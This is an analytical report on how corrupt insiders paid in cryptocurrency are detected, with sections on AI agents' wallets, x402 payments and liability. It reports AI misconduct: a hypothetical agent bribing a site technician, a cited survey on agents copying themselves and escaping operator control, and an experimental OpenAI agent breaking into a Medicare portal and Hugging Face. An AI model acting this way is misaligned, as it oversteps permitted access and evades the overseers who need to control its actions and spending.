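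Gambaryan did this work with simpler tools than police have now. *We got a deeper look at how law enforcement uses Bitcoin forensics*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, credits ordinary investigative work and simple analysis of the ledger, and mentions a new website that grouped wallets into clusters. An exchange today would probably flag money that came so directly from a darknet market, so the case may understate what screening can do when a payment has a criminal source.

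Force pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he admitted falsifying official reports and putting the stolen payments into his own account. A court sentenced him for extortion, money laundering and obstruction of justice.

### Shaun Bridges and the victim who couldn't call the police

The inquiry into Force also led to Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent who was the task force's bitcoin expert. In January 2013 the task force arrested a Silk Road employee, who handed over his administrator login. On the day he showed the agents how it worked, somebody used it to reset sellers' passwords and steal about 20,000 bitcoin. Gambaryan valued those bitcoin at about $350,000 on the day of the theft. The Basel Institute puts the two agents' thefts at tens of millions of dollars, which probably reflects later prices.

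Ulbricht noticed the theft at once. Unlike a bank, he could not go to the police, so he investigated it himself. He identified an account called Number13 that had received some of the stolen money, but its user claimed to be a victim too, and Ulbricht apologised. He blamed the arrested employee and paid Nob to have him killed. The task force then faked the murder.

Gambaryan traced at least 2,430 of the stolen bitcoin to an account at Mt. Gox. Between March and May 2013, Mt. Gox sent more than $820,000 to an investment account belonging to a company that Bridges had just set up. The money arrived in nine transfers, each below $100,000. Two days after the last transfer, Bridges swore the affidavit for a warrant to seize $2.1 million from Mt. Gox.

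As a police officer, Bridges could also check whether anyone suspected him. In April 2014, Bitstamp's lawyer told him in confidence that the exchange intended to report Force. Over the next few days, an analyst who worked with Bridges searched a government database for financial reports on Bridges and Force, perhaps at Bridges's request. In early 2015, Bridges asked Coinbase staff whether anyone could trace Mt. Gox accounts. They found this odd because he was supposedly calling about an unrelated case. He later pleaded guilty.

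### Yao Qian's hardware wallets

Yao Qian knew far more about blockchains than most people who take bribes, because he had run the Chinese central bank's research institute for digital currency. He later held a senior post at the securities regulator. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV described his case in a documentary called *Technology Empowers Anti-Corruption*. The exchange MEXC has a detailed summary on its website.

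In 2018 Yao used his influence to help a businessman named Zhang issue a token and raise 20,000 ether through an exchange. Zhang gave him 2,000 ether in return. Yao's longtime subordinate, Jiang Guoqing, set up an address to receive the coins and transferred them to Yao's wallet. CCTV valued them at 60 million yuan (more than $8 million), using the highest price ether later reached. They were worth much less when Yao received them.

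In a drawer in Yao's office, investigators found three hardware wallets, small devices that look like USB sticks and hold a wallet's keys. They reconstructed the payment from the ledger, and Jiang confessed to his part in it. They also examined a villa in Beijing that Yao had bought for more than 20 million yuan. His declared bank accounts looked normal, but by comparing them with government databases, they found accounts he controlled under other people's names. They traced the money for the villa back through four layers of accounts to a cryptocurrency exchange. One payment of 10 million yuan had come from converted coins.

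Together, this evidence is convincing, but it is unclear from MEXC's summary which part investigators found first. If the inquiry began with the villa, Yao's spending exposed him and the ledger confirmed it. It could equally have begun with Jiang, or with another businessman who had paid Yao 12 million yuan through a company. The documentary's makers also had reason to emphasise technology, as its title suggests, and to persuade other officials that they would be caught.

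The Communist Party expelled Yao in November 2024, about six years after the payment, and referred him for prosecution. The record of the ether payment was still on the ledger when investigators needed it, as it would be in the technician's case. As far as the public account shows, nobody had used that record for most of those six years.

Like Boring, the Chinese investigators concluded that cryptocurrency is of little use until someone cashes it out, and that its true nature becomes obvious at that point. This fits an official who buys a villa, but a technician who sells 12,000 USDT and pays off a credit card leaves much less to notice. The investigators then searched for accounts under relatives' names, which few employers could do.

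### Patrick Yaroch's confession

FBI agent Patrick Yaroch stole from wallets that his own agency was investigating. The Block's *Ex-FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.47 million in crypto from wallets* (2026) describes the facts he admitted in November 2026. By December 2024 at the latest, he was searching FBI databases, one of them classified, for the credentials to suspects' wallets. He then made about 100 transfers from at least 79 wallets connected to 35 investigations. The thefts ranged from 81 cents to more than $580,000. After each theft, he kept checking the FBI's systems to make sure nobody had noticed.

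Yaroch apparently confessed before anyone had caught him. IBTimes UK's *FBI Agent Admits to Stealing $2.47M in Crypto From 35 Investigations* reports that he contacted a Justice Department employee on 28 July 2026 and asked for a meeting. He confessed the next day, saying that the secret was eating him up inside. By then he had been stealing for about 20 months. None of the published accounts mentions an earlier inquiry, though the FBI might not disclose one.

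The agent's confession was incomplete. PYMNTS's *FBI Agent Allegedly Admits to $1 Million Crypto Theft* (2026) summarises the affidavit filed days later, which describes around ten transfers totalling roughly a million dollars. The plea covers about ten times as many transfers and two and a half times as much money. Once investigators knew which wallets were his, the ledger would have helped them find the other transfers, although The Block does not explain how they arrived at the higher figures.

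Before the confession, the FBI already held credentials for the wallets Yaroch was robbing, an advantage that almost no one looking for a bribe has. Simple software can send an alert whenever a known address makes a payment. But most of the wallets belonged to suspects, who could be expected to move their own money, so a payment would not necessarily have looked like theft. Neither the suspects nor the two hostile states that owned some of the wallets were likely to report a theft to the FBI. The agency had less excuse for missing at least one transfer from a wallet it had funded itself for an operation. That wallet's payments were public, but this would not have helped if nobody was watching it.

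Yaroch also used an exchange that checks customers' identities. In November 2025 he emptied two wallets into his own bitcoin wallet, sent the bitcoin through a swap service with privacy features and converted some of it into Monero. He then moved the money through two more blockchains to his account at Kraken. Over about the next seven weeks he transferred about $93,000 to a bank account, an average of about $13,000 a week, and used it to pay credit card debts and $20,000 towards a Lexus. Those sums are similar to the technician's single withdrawal. The published accounts mention no report from Kraken or the bank, but such reports are confidential, so one may have been filed and not read.

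Agents still had trouble securing the money after Yaroch confessed. He offered them a piece of paper that seemed to contain his seed phrase, the list of words that restores a wallet's keys, then asked for it back when they told him he had the right to remain silent. By the time they found the wallet, $1.02 million had left it. He then told them which lending platform held the funds. He is due to be sentenced in March 2027.

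### Cases with a thinner record

One comparable theft was closer in size to the technician's bribe. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Evans, a Secret Service agent in Phoenix, took about $56,000 in cryptocurrency from a device in the agency's evidence vault in early 2022. He sent it through several exchanges to his own bank accounts and used some of it to pay debts, and he pleaded guilty.

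The Basel Institute on Governance lists several cases of bribery. In Hong Kong, prosecutors charged two employees of China Construction Bank in June 2025 with accepting about $470,000 in cryptocurrency. They had allegedly authenticated false documents for Vesttoo, a now-bankrupt Israeli company. A Russian investigator took bitcoin worth tens of millions of dollars from a criminal group in return for not confiscating its holdings. The institute doesn't explain how either case came to light. In the first, the false documents could have exposed the scheme as soon as somebody tried to rely on them, even without evidence from the ledger.

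A Ukrainian member of parliament received an eight-year sentence in 2024 for offering a bribe of 46,000 euros in bitcoin to secure money for reconstruction projects. Anyone who is offered a bribe, or offered secrets for sale, can report it before there is a payment to trace. Jonathan Toebbe, an American navy engineer, mailed an offer of secrets to a foreign government, which passed it to the FBI. Agents then posed as buyers and paid him in Monero, whose concealment could not protect him from the people sending it.

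Ledger evidence may have contributed at an earlier stage in the case of John Daghita, whom U.S. prosecutors accuse of stealing more than $46 million in cryptocurrency from the U.S. Marshals Service. ZachXBT, the independent investigator who linked the Bitget and Binance thefts, alleged that Daghita is the son of an executive at a company that helped the service manage seized coins. The Block does not report what first drew attention to the theft. Daghita has been indicted but not convicted.

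### How the inquiries began

| Insider | Access misused | Sum and coin | First trigger | Role of the ledger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Force, DEA agent | Information about the Silk Road investigation | 1,295 bitcoin in two payments, about $148,000 | Reports by Bitstamp and Venmo | Linked both payments to his exchange account | Pleaded guilty; sentenced |
| Shaun Bridges, Secret Service agent | Administrator login (theft) | About 20,000 bitcoin, $350,000 at the time | Inquiry into Force | Linked stolen bitcoin to Mt. Gox | Pleaded guilty |
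| Yao Qian, Chinese official | Influence over token sales | 2,000 ether | Not stated | Linked the payment to his wallet | Expelled from the party; referred for prosecution |
| Patrick Yaroch, FBI agent | Wallet credentials (theft) | About $2.47 million in several coins | His own confession | Probably helped to count the thefts | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
| Jonathan Toebbe, navy engineer | Secrets | Monero | A foreign government passed his offer to the FBI | None needed, since the FBI was the payer | Pleaded guilty |
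| Two bank employees, Hong Kong | Authentication of documents | About $470,000, coin not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Charged |
| Russian investigator | Power to confiscate | Bitcoin worth tens of millions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated | Convicted |

The ledger did not expose the insider in any of the four rows, out of seven, where the trigger is known. It did later provide proof against at least three insiders (Force, Bridges and Yao). This fits the Basel Institute's claim that bribes are hard to identify without prior knowledge of the scheme. It also supports Marrinan's point that the evidence lasts, but not his hope that suspects will be found through data.

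Four is a very small number, though, and Force and Bridges came out of the same inquiry, which leaves three independent cases. Suppose that the ledger actually starts a quarter of all such inquiries. The chance of finding no example among three cases chosen at random would still be 42 percent:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

So the table is evidence against the idea that screening the ledger exposes most corrupt insiders, but screening could still expose a substantial minority. The cases also weren't chosen at random. Other kinds of insider, such as the support contractors whom criminals bribed for Coinbase customers' data, or people whom foreign intelligence services recruit online, may be exposed in different ways.

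### Why caught cases cannot give a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all bribes paid that are discovered. It can't be calculated from case files alone, because they cover only the discovered bribes. Ten discovered bribes could be ten out of 12, a detection rate of 83 percent, or ten out of 1,000, a rate of 1 percent.

Insiders who get caught are also likely to be unusual. Force sent a forged subpoena to one company and joked about the NSA with another, while more than $750,000 passed through his bank accounts in about a year, and Yao bought a villa. An insider who took one modest payment and spent it slowly would give far fewer people reason to ask questions and be less likely to appear in a court record. The typical bribe is therefore probably smaller, and the typical recipient more careful, than the known cases suggest.

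The files also give an incomplete account of methods. Prosecutors filed one paragraph of Gambaryan's affidavit under seal, and he states that the document omits some of what he knew. Police who used a secret screening tool to find a suspect might describe only the subpoena that followed, which would hide cases in which the ledger provided the first lead. But prosecutors and state broadcasters like to show that the authorities can trace cryptocurrency, so published accounts may overstate the ledger's importance as proof.

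Yaroch's confession is valuable because it didn't depend on anyone detecting him. If many insiders confessed for reasons unrelated to their risk of being caught, the share whom the authorities already suspected would be a fair estimate of the detection rate. A single confession shows only that a long series of thefts can go unnoticed.

Biologists have a way of estimating how many animals they have not seen, and it could in principle work for bribes. Suppose that exchanges' reports expose 20 bribed insiders in some country, and tips from colleagues expose 15, with five people on both lists. Tips caught five of the 20 people whom the exchanges had found, or a quarter. If tips also catch a quarter of all bribed insiders, the total must be:

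15 / 0.25 = 60

The two lists contain 30 different people, so if the estimate of 60 bribed insiders is right, half would have escaped both. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That assumption is doubtful, because the same recklessness brought Force to the attention of both Bitstamp and Venmo. Careless people will appear on both lists more often than the estimate assumes, and careful people on neither, so the estimate would be too low and the detection rate of one half too high.

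### Ten bribes among a million wallets

Suppose an analytics firm screens a million wallets without waiting for a trigger, and ten of them have received a bribe. Its rule flags 80 percent of those ten and only 1 percent of the rest. These invented figures are generous, because nobody has shown that any rule can recognise bribes so well.

The rule finds eight of the ten bribes. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 wallets, which is about 10,000. Only one flag in about 1,250 is right:

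8 / (8 + 10,000) = 0.08 percent

At an hour per flag, an analyst would need 10,000 hours to check them all, or more than five years of full-time work, and an hour might not be enough. The former OKX employee who spoke to ICIJ had only a few minutes for each alert.

The problem is more the rarity of bribes than the quality of the rule. If a third of the wallets had received bribes, roughly the share of laundering in MixGuard's data, about 98 percent of the same rule's flags would be correct. For at least half of its flags to be correct among the million wallets, the rule could flag no more than eight honest ones, an error rate of about one in 125,000.

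Requiring several clues at once is a more realistic way to cut false alarms. Suppose each clue appears in 80 percent of wallets that received bribes and 1 percent of those that didn't, and the clues are independent.

| Clues required | Bribed wallets flagged, on average | Honest wallets flagged, on average | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08 percent |
| Two | 6.4 | 100 | 6 percent |
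| Three | 5.1 | 1 | 84 percent |

If the firm required three clues before raising a flag, it would miss about half of the bribes but could act on nearly every flag. Three independent clues are hard to find on the ledger alone. A new wallet, a few round payments and a single transfer to an exchange are not independent, because they tend to occur together whenever an ordinary person is first paid in cryptocurrency. The clues that led Bitstamp to report Force were more useful because they came from different sources, including his login records and his own replies.

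An employer can improve the odds by screening fewer people. Suppose 200 workers at a site can switch off its alarms and one of them has taken a bribe. Applying the one-clue rule to all their wallets would produce about two false alarms and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the bribed worker. A security team could investigate three people in a week. But the employer would need to know which wallets its workers use, and the bribed worker would have a strong reason not to disclose the one that received the bribe.

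## How AI systems hold and spend cryptocurrency

In the known bribery cases, a person decided to pay the insider, but software can now make payments on its own. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal using tools such as a web browser or an email account, usually with a language model choosing each step. If one of those tools is a wallet, the agent can send money without a person approving each payment. How much an investigator can learn about such a wallet depends largely on who controls its private key.

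### Who controls the keys

Some agents have no access to their wallet's private key. A company holds the key, and the agent asks the company to make each payment, such as 5 USDC to a certain address. The company checks the request against its rules, then signs and broadcasts the transaction. Sogeti Labs lists controls that these wallets can combine, including spending limits, screening of every transaction, and storage of the key in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that other software can't read. The company knows who opened the account, or at least which email address they used. It can also log every request, including those it refuses.

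Alternatively, the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) can keep overall control of the wallet and give the agent limited permission to spend. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a smart contract can hold the money and let the agent's key spend no more than, say, 100 dollars a day. The limit holds even if somebody tricks the agent. At that rate, a wallet would need 50 days to send the technician 5,000 dollars and 200 days to send all 20,000. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, also describes circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions if it starts spending unusually fast. The ledger shows the limits and the address that set them, so an investigator has a second address to trace.

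An agent can also hold its own key, typically in a file on the server where it runs. No wallet company has then checked anyone's identity. The operator can usually log in to the server, copy the key and empty the wallet. In such cases, the best evidence is in the agent's logs and the bills for the server and the language model, rather than on the ledger.

| Who holds the key | Who can stop a payment | Likely identity records | Likely activity records |
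|---|---|---|---|
| A wallet company | The company or the operator | The account holder's details, with documents if the company checks identities | Requests, refusals, payments and logins |
| The agent, within limits that the operator sets in a smart contract | The operator, or the contract if the payment exceeds the limit | None on the ledger, but an exchange may know who funded the wallet | Limits and payments on the ledger; the agent's logs |
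| The agent, with no limits | The operator, by shutting down the server or moving the money | Bills for the server and the language model | Payments on the ledger; the agent's logs, if anyone kept them |

In each arrangement, a stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the tokens.

### One x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, which the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a little-used status code that the web's designers reserved for paid pages in the 1990s. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) reports that a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took over x402 in April 2026.

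Suppose an agent needs a company's financial records, which a website sells for two cents.

1. The agent requests the records from the website's server.
2. The server answers with the 402 code, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move exactly 0.02 USDC to that address. The authorisation expires after a set time and contains a unique number, so nobody can use it twice.
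4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that handles payments for sellers, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The USDC contract moves the two cents, and the server delivers the records.

The whole exchange takes about a second. The ledger then shows the facilitator's address along with the usual details of a transfer. It doesn't show what the agent bought, though the seller's server may have logged the request and the IP address it came from.

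Because the facilitator pays the fee, x402 also removes one clue to a new wallet's owner, the source of its fee money.

Facilitators might keep useful records, but an investigator would first have to identify them. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain data company, found that 20 wallets relayed nine out of ten payments of this type on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. One wallet had funded all 20 in nearly identical instalments, so they probably belong to a single system, but Bitquery couldn't establish whose. The only address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator settled no payments on Base in the period studied.

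### How much agents spend

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million that looked like real commerce.

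A script that runs every hour leaves the same record as an AI agent, so Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required them to keep this up for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. The results were 7.5 percent and 0.6 percent:

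25.62 million × 0.075 = $1.92 million

25.62 million × 0.006 = about $154,000

Hodge's conclusion that most x402 volume doesn't come from agents is therefore about the amount of money, not the number of payments. It also depends on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge admits that the tests may miss agents with a single job, such as one that buys the same weather report every morning. They could also count some scripts as agents, since a simple program can buy from several sellers at different prices.

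A month later, Chainalysis reported more than 138 million x402 payments on Base alone. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) presented this figure as evidence of a boom in purchases by AI. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report, explains that the figure covers 16 months and counts payments, not users or dollars. More than 87 percent of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

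Chainalysis also found that, among wallets that had paid on at least two days, 70.6 percent of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3 percent of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. The median time between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. These figures suggest that people now set up wallets for a particular job and keep using them. They don't show that an AI is choosing what to buy, because someone running an ordinary script would also top up its wallet.

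Other counts differ even more, mainly because they include different things. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives $15.0 million after adjustments. Bitquery counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation, whether or not it was part of an x402 purchase, and got $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. About 88 percent of that passed through a single bridge contract.

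| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | Base, 16 months to September 2026 | Over 138 million | Not part of the count |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | All payments of the same type on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

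Bitquery's data also show that the number of payments can be misleading. One wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, or about three every second. If Chainalysis included them, that one pair of addresses accounts for nearly a tenth of its total. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses made another 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. These two groups of payments made up 83 percent of what Bitquery calls agent payments, which it defines by their tiny size. Its headline figure of about $57,000 for all agent payments on Base and Polygon is too low, because the one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that much.

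Hodge and Chainalysis therefore mostly agree on the facts. Software makes a great many tiny payments through x402, and the ledger doesn't show how many of them an AI chose to make. Hodge's range is the better guide to AI spending because Hodge at least tries to separate agents from scripts. Hodge also estimates that agents on x402 move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test better than the permissive one.

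These counts all miss agents that send tokens directly to an address, as any wallet can. If an AI wallet had made the technician's four USDT payments on Tron, none of the counts would include them.

### Software that hires people

An agent can buy data or computing power from other software, but needs a person to photograph a shopfront or collect a parcel. On sites such as RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026, people list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the listings, book someone and pay them in stablecoins.

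The two sides have no reason to trust each other, so the payment may go through escrow. Suppose an agent offers 40 USDC for photographs of a building. It deposits the money in a smart contract, the worker uploads the pictures, and the contract pays once somebody confirms that they meet the description. Developers are writing a common Ethereum standard for such contracts, ERC-8183, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026). The hard part is deciding who confirms the work. If the client's own software does, the client can withhold payment for good photographs.

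An escrow contract requires only the two parties' wallet addresses, not their names. A marketplace can check its workers' identity documents, as many employers do, but when the client is an AI agent, checking the client means finding out who registered the agent. The site may not know this if it accepts stablecoins from any self-held wallet. It would still have the task description, the messages and the worker's profile, from which an investigator could learn far more than from the ledger entry.

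There is little independent evidence of how often software hires people. A site's registration figures count people who want such work, whether or not they have done any. The x402 counts don't help much either, because most of the payments are too small to pay a person for even a minute's work, and Hodge's merchant categories cover AI services, finance, data and new tokens but not human labour. Hodge also excludes sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which would remove most people who had done a few jobs for one or two agents.

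According to Bitquery, the median seller on Base earned only $2.50 in August 2026, and fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers received any payment in August. Most sellers who had taken at least ten payments in July were still active in August, but there were only about 1,300 of them, and there is no evidence that any were people working for hire.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Supporters of AI wallets argue that the existing financial system shuts agents out. Four Pillars' *Agentic x402 A to Z*, an industry research report, points out that identity checks require a human face, subscriptions are billed monthly and websites are designed for somebody to click buttons. Some projects go further and claim that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive on its own.

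Allen and colleagues reject that claim because it confuses three things. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for programs that nobody can tamper with or shut down. A wallet provides automation, meaning the agent can pay without waiting for approval. It provides neither kind of autonomy, since it doesn't make the agent more intelligent and the operator can still switch off the server. Banks and card companies can also automate payments, although Allen and colleagues concede that a blockchain is less likely to block a payment or treat an agent differently from a person.

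The same survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a serious possibility. An agent might copy itself to other computers and pay for them from its own wallet, either because somebody designed it to or because it escaped its operator's control. In one study the survey cites, AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many, but not all, of the steps needed to spread to outside servers, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. These studies tested earlier models, and Allen and colleagues expect such abilities to improve quickly.

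Their argument is convincing for an ordinary agent on a server that its operator controls. But an operator who gives an agent a budget and checks the balance once a month might never have heard of a payment to the technician, even though they could have prevented it. Hodge notes that x402 has no step for a person to review the payment between the agent's signature and settlement. Investigators can usually expect to find somebody who controlled the agent, but they would need its logs or instructions to show that this person intended the payment.

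### Identifying the person or firm behind an agent

Developers have proposed several ways to tie an agent to its owner. A standard called ERC-8004 creates public registries on Ethereum where owners can list their agents, describe what they do and collect reviews. According to Sogeti Labs, 13,000 agents registered in one day. But registration is voluntary, and Hodge says that most participants haven't made a claim of ownership and that nobody verifies the claims that are made. Allen and colleagues find the same weakness in Agent Cards, descriptions that agents show one another under a separate protocol. An owner can write anything on a card, and recording it on a blockchain proves that somebody wrote it but not that it's true.

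Reviews warn others only after an agent has done harm, and an anonymous owner can abandon that agent and register a new one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Existing payment systems handle this poorly, according to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick. If the user has signed an instruction to spend up to 200 dollars on train tickets, a later dispute can start from that document. OpenZeppelin reports that in April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in.

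Other developers want an agent to prove which program it is running. An enclave can produce a signed statement that identifies the code inside it, and a language model in the enclave could inspect that code for hidden faults without revealing it to anyone else. This might reassure someone about to do business with the agent, but it wouldn't identify the agent's owner. Allen and colleagues also ask whether someone could write harmful code that passes the inspection.

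These proposals may also be difficult to make universal. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that four major payment standards appeared within a year, each covering a different part of the process. Although an honest merchant may refuse to deal with an unidentified agent, a worker taking a bribe has good reason not to ask for identification, and the payer can use an ordinary transfer that requires none.

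### Who answers for the payment

Software isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent. This causes few difficulties for ordinary purchases. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The parties to the contract are the people or firms that use the programs. Similarly, an operator who orders an agent to bribe a technician is as responsible as one who sends the money by hand.

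Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody wanted the payment. Dune, a blockchain data company, relays a warning from the investment firm Electric Capital that liability is unclear if an agent overspends, causes damage or is hacked. Bribery laws generally require intent, so prosecutors might have no case against an operator whose agent paid the technician on its own initiative. The site's owner could still sue the operator for negligence, perhaps by arguing that no careful firm would give an agent 20,000 dollars without a spending limit. The technician's liability is clearer, because someone who knowingly sells access to a guarded site can't defend themselves by saying that the buyer was a machine.

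Financial regulation does little to help find the operator. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an article from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that regulators who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency didn't foresee software making transactions with no human involved. In the United States, for example, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, treats companies that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that holds its own key and pays other self-held wallets may therefore never deal with a company that has to check its customers.

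The prosecutions of Tornado Cash's developers suggest how courts might approach the question. Allen and colleagues say the argument there depended on whether the developers were running a service, not on whether they had written the original code. By that reasoning, the firm that deploys an agent and keeps it running is a more natural target for prosecutors than the company that trained its language model. But different firms may supply the agent, the wallet and the server, while a customer sets the task, and each can blame the others.

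Some legal scholars have proposed giving blockchain systems legal personality, which lawmakers might extend to agents. The site's owner could then sue the agent itself, but could recover only what was left in its wallet.

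## Would a payment from an AI system's wallet to a worker surface?

Suppose an AI agent contacted the technician online, offered money for breaking the site's rules, and sent the same four payments of 5,000 USDT on Tron from its wallet. None of the known bribery cases has a payer like this, so whether anyone would find out has to be inferred from thefts, exchange records and bribes between people. The answer depends mostly on where the agent's money came from and what the technician did with it.

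| Case | Who can see something | What might prompt them to look | What could prove it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator funded the wallet from an exchange account | The exchange, which knows the operator's name | Very little, unless the operator notices the missing money | The exchange's records and the ledger, for the payer |
| The wallet held money from a reported theft | Police, analytics firms, exchanges and the stablecoin's issuer | Labels on the stolen money | The ledger, for the route but not the purpose |
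| The wallet earned its money lawfully | The agent's customers | Nothing on the ledger | Customers' records and bills for the agent's server |
| The technician sells USDT at an identity-checked exchange | The exchange, and perhaps the tax authority | A label, or a deposit that doesn't fit the customer | The exchange's records, for the recipient |
| The technician never uses such an exchange | Nobody with a name to attach | Spending, a tip or a confession | The technician's phone or the agent's messages |

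### Where the agent's money came from

An operator who buys USDT at an identity-checked exchange and withdraws it to the agent's wallet leaves a record in their own name. British exchanges report only the total that each customer sends to outside wallets, but must keep the wallet addresses for at least five years after the reporting period, according to *Transfers to external wallet addresses*, official guidance on the OECD's reporting framework. An investigator who had the agent's address could see on the ledger which exchange had funded it and ask that exchange for the customer's name. But the exchange would have no reason to raise the matter itself, because it saw only a customer moving stablecoins to a private wallet, and neither that wallet nor the technician's is labelled.

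Stolen money would attract far more attention. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block money that came from them. Tether might similarly freeze the technician's USDT, or the exchange's software might flag the deposit of 12,000 USDT. Neither is certain, since addresses are often labelled late, and Huione's money kept arriving at Binance and OKX even after the US Treasury had publicly named the firm. A flag would show only that the technician had received stolen money. The technician could claim to have sold a car to a stranger, and an analyst who knew nothing about the guarded site would have little reason to suspect a bribe.

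An agent could also earn the money by selling data or services. The ledger would then show payments from many customers and no transfer from an exchange that knows the operator's identity. At the moment, few agents could save $20,000 this way. At Hodge's average of 26 cents per x402 payment, it would take almost 77,000 sales, and the median seller on Base in Bitquery's data earned $2.50 in a month. But one well-paid job would be enough. Investigators who had found the wallet could ask its customers which website they had bought from, then ask the hosting company who paid for the server. Each request takes time, and police might not make that effort over a single bribe.

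### What the technician does with it

If the technician sells the 12,000 USDT at an exchange that checks identity, the sale links the payment to the technician's name. The exchange would screen the money just as if a person had sent it, and police could get the name with the same subpoena. If the agent's money was unlabelled, the exchange would look closer only if the payment didn't fit the technician's job or past trading.

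If the technician never uses such an exchange, the payments remain on the ledger, but investigators would need the technician's phone, the agent's messages or a witness to establish whose address received them. As in the older cases, an investigation would most likely begin with something the technician does off the ledger, such as spending too freely or confessing.

A payment is hardest to detect when the money has no label and the technician makes one modest sale or none. This combination is plausible, and nothing on the ledger would then start an inquiry.

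### What changes when the payer is software

An AI payer has no identity documents, so a company that wants to verify its customer has to find out whom the agent works for. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) explains that a website can't tell which user an agent represents or whether that user approved the spending. Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026, and complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI. Meta replied that users approve every transaction, but they do so inside Muse, where Amazon can't check it.

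Proof, an identity company in Boston, has introduced a protocol called x401. Before approving a transaction, a website can use it to require that the agent show a link to a person whose government ID and biometric signature someone has verified. The technician wouldn't ask for that link. But if the agent had used x401 to shop from the same wallet, the shop might have a verified name for the wallet's address.

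Investigators also can't question an AI payer as they questioned Yao Qian's subordinate, who confessed to his part in the payment. They could run the same AI model again and ask why it paid the technician, but unless it had notes from the time, it would generate an explanation without any memory of the payment.

On the other hand, an agent may leave a fuller written record than a human briber. It works by producing text and calling tools, so its logs can include its task, its messages to the technician, any reasons it wrote down before paying, and the request to the wallet. Investigators can check the logged amount, time and recipient of each payment against the ledger, but not the messages or reasons. An operator who ordered the bribe could also delete the whole log.

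### OpenAI's logs and the Medicare portal

In a 2026 incident in Australia, an agent did something its operator had not authorised, and the operator had the records. The incident involved no payment, but it is a useful test of how much operator logs can help.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the agent couldn't get the figures, it found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for statistics on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

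Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August, perhaps because of the time difference. OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

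The logs let OpenAI find the incident and explain what the agent had been trying to do, which it could not have done from a ledger entry. But OpenAI searched them only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and it began checking earlier activity for other victims. Force's exchange records and the record of Yao's ether payment also existed for some time before anyone had a reason to read them.

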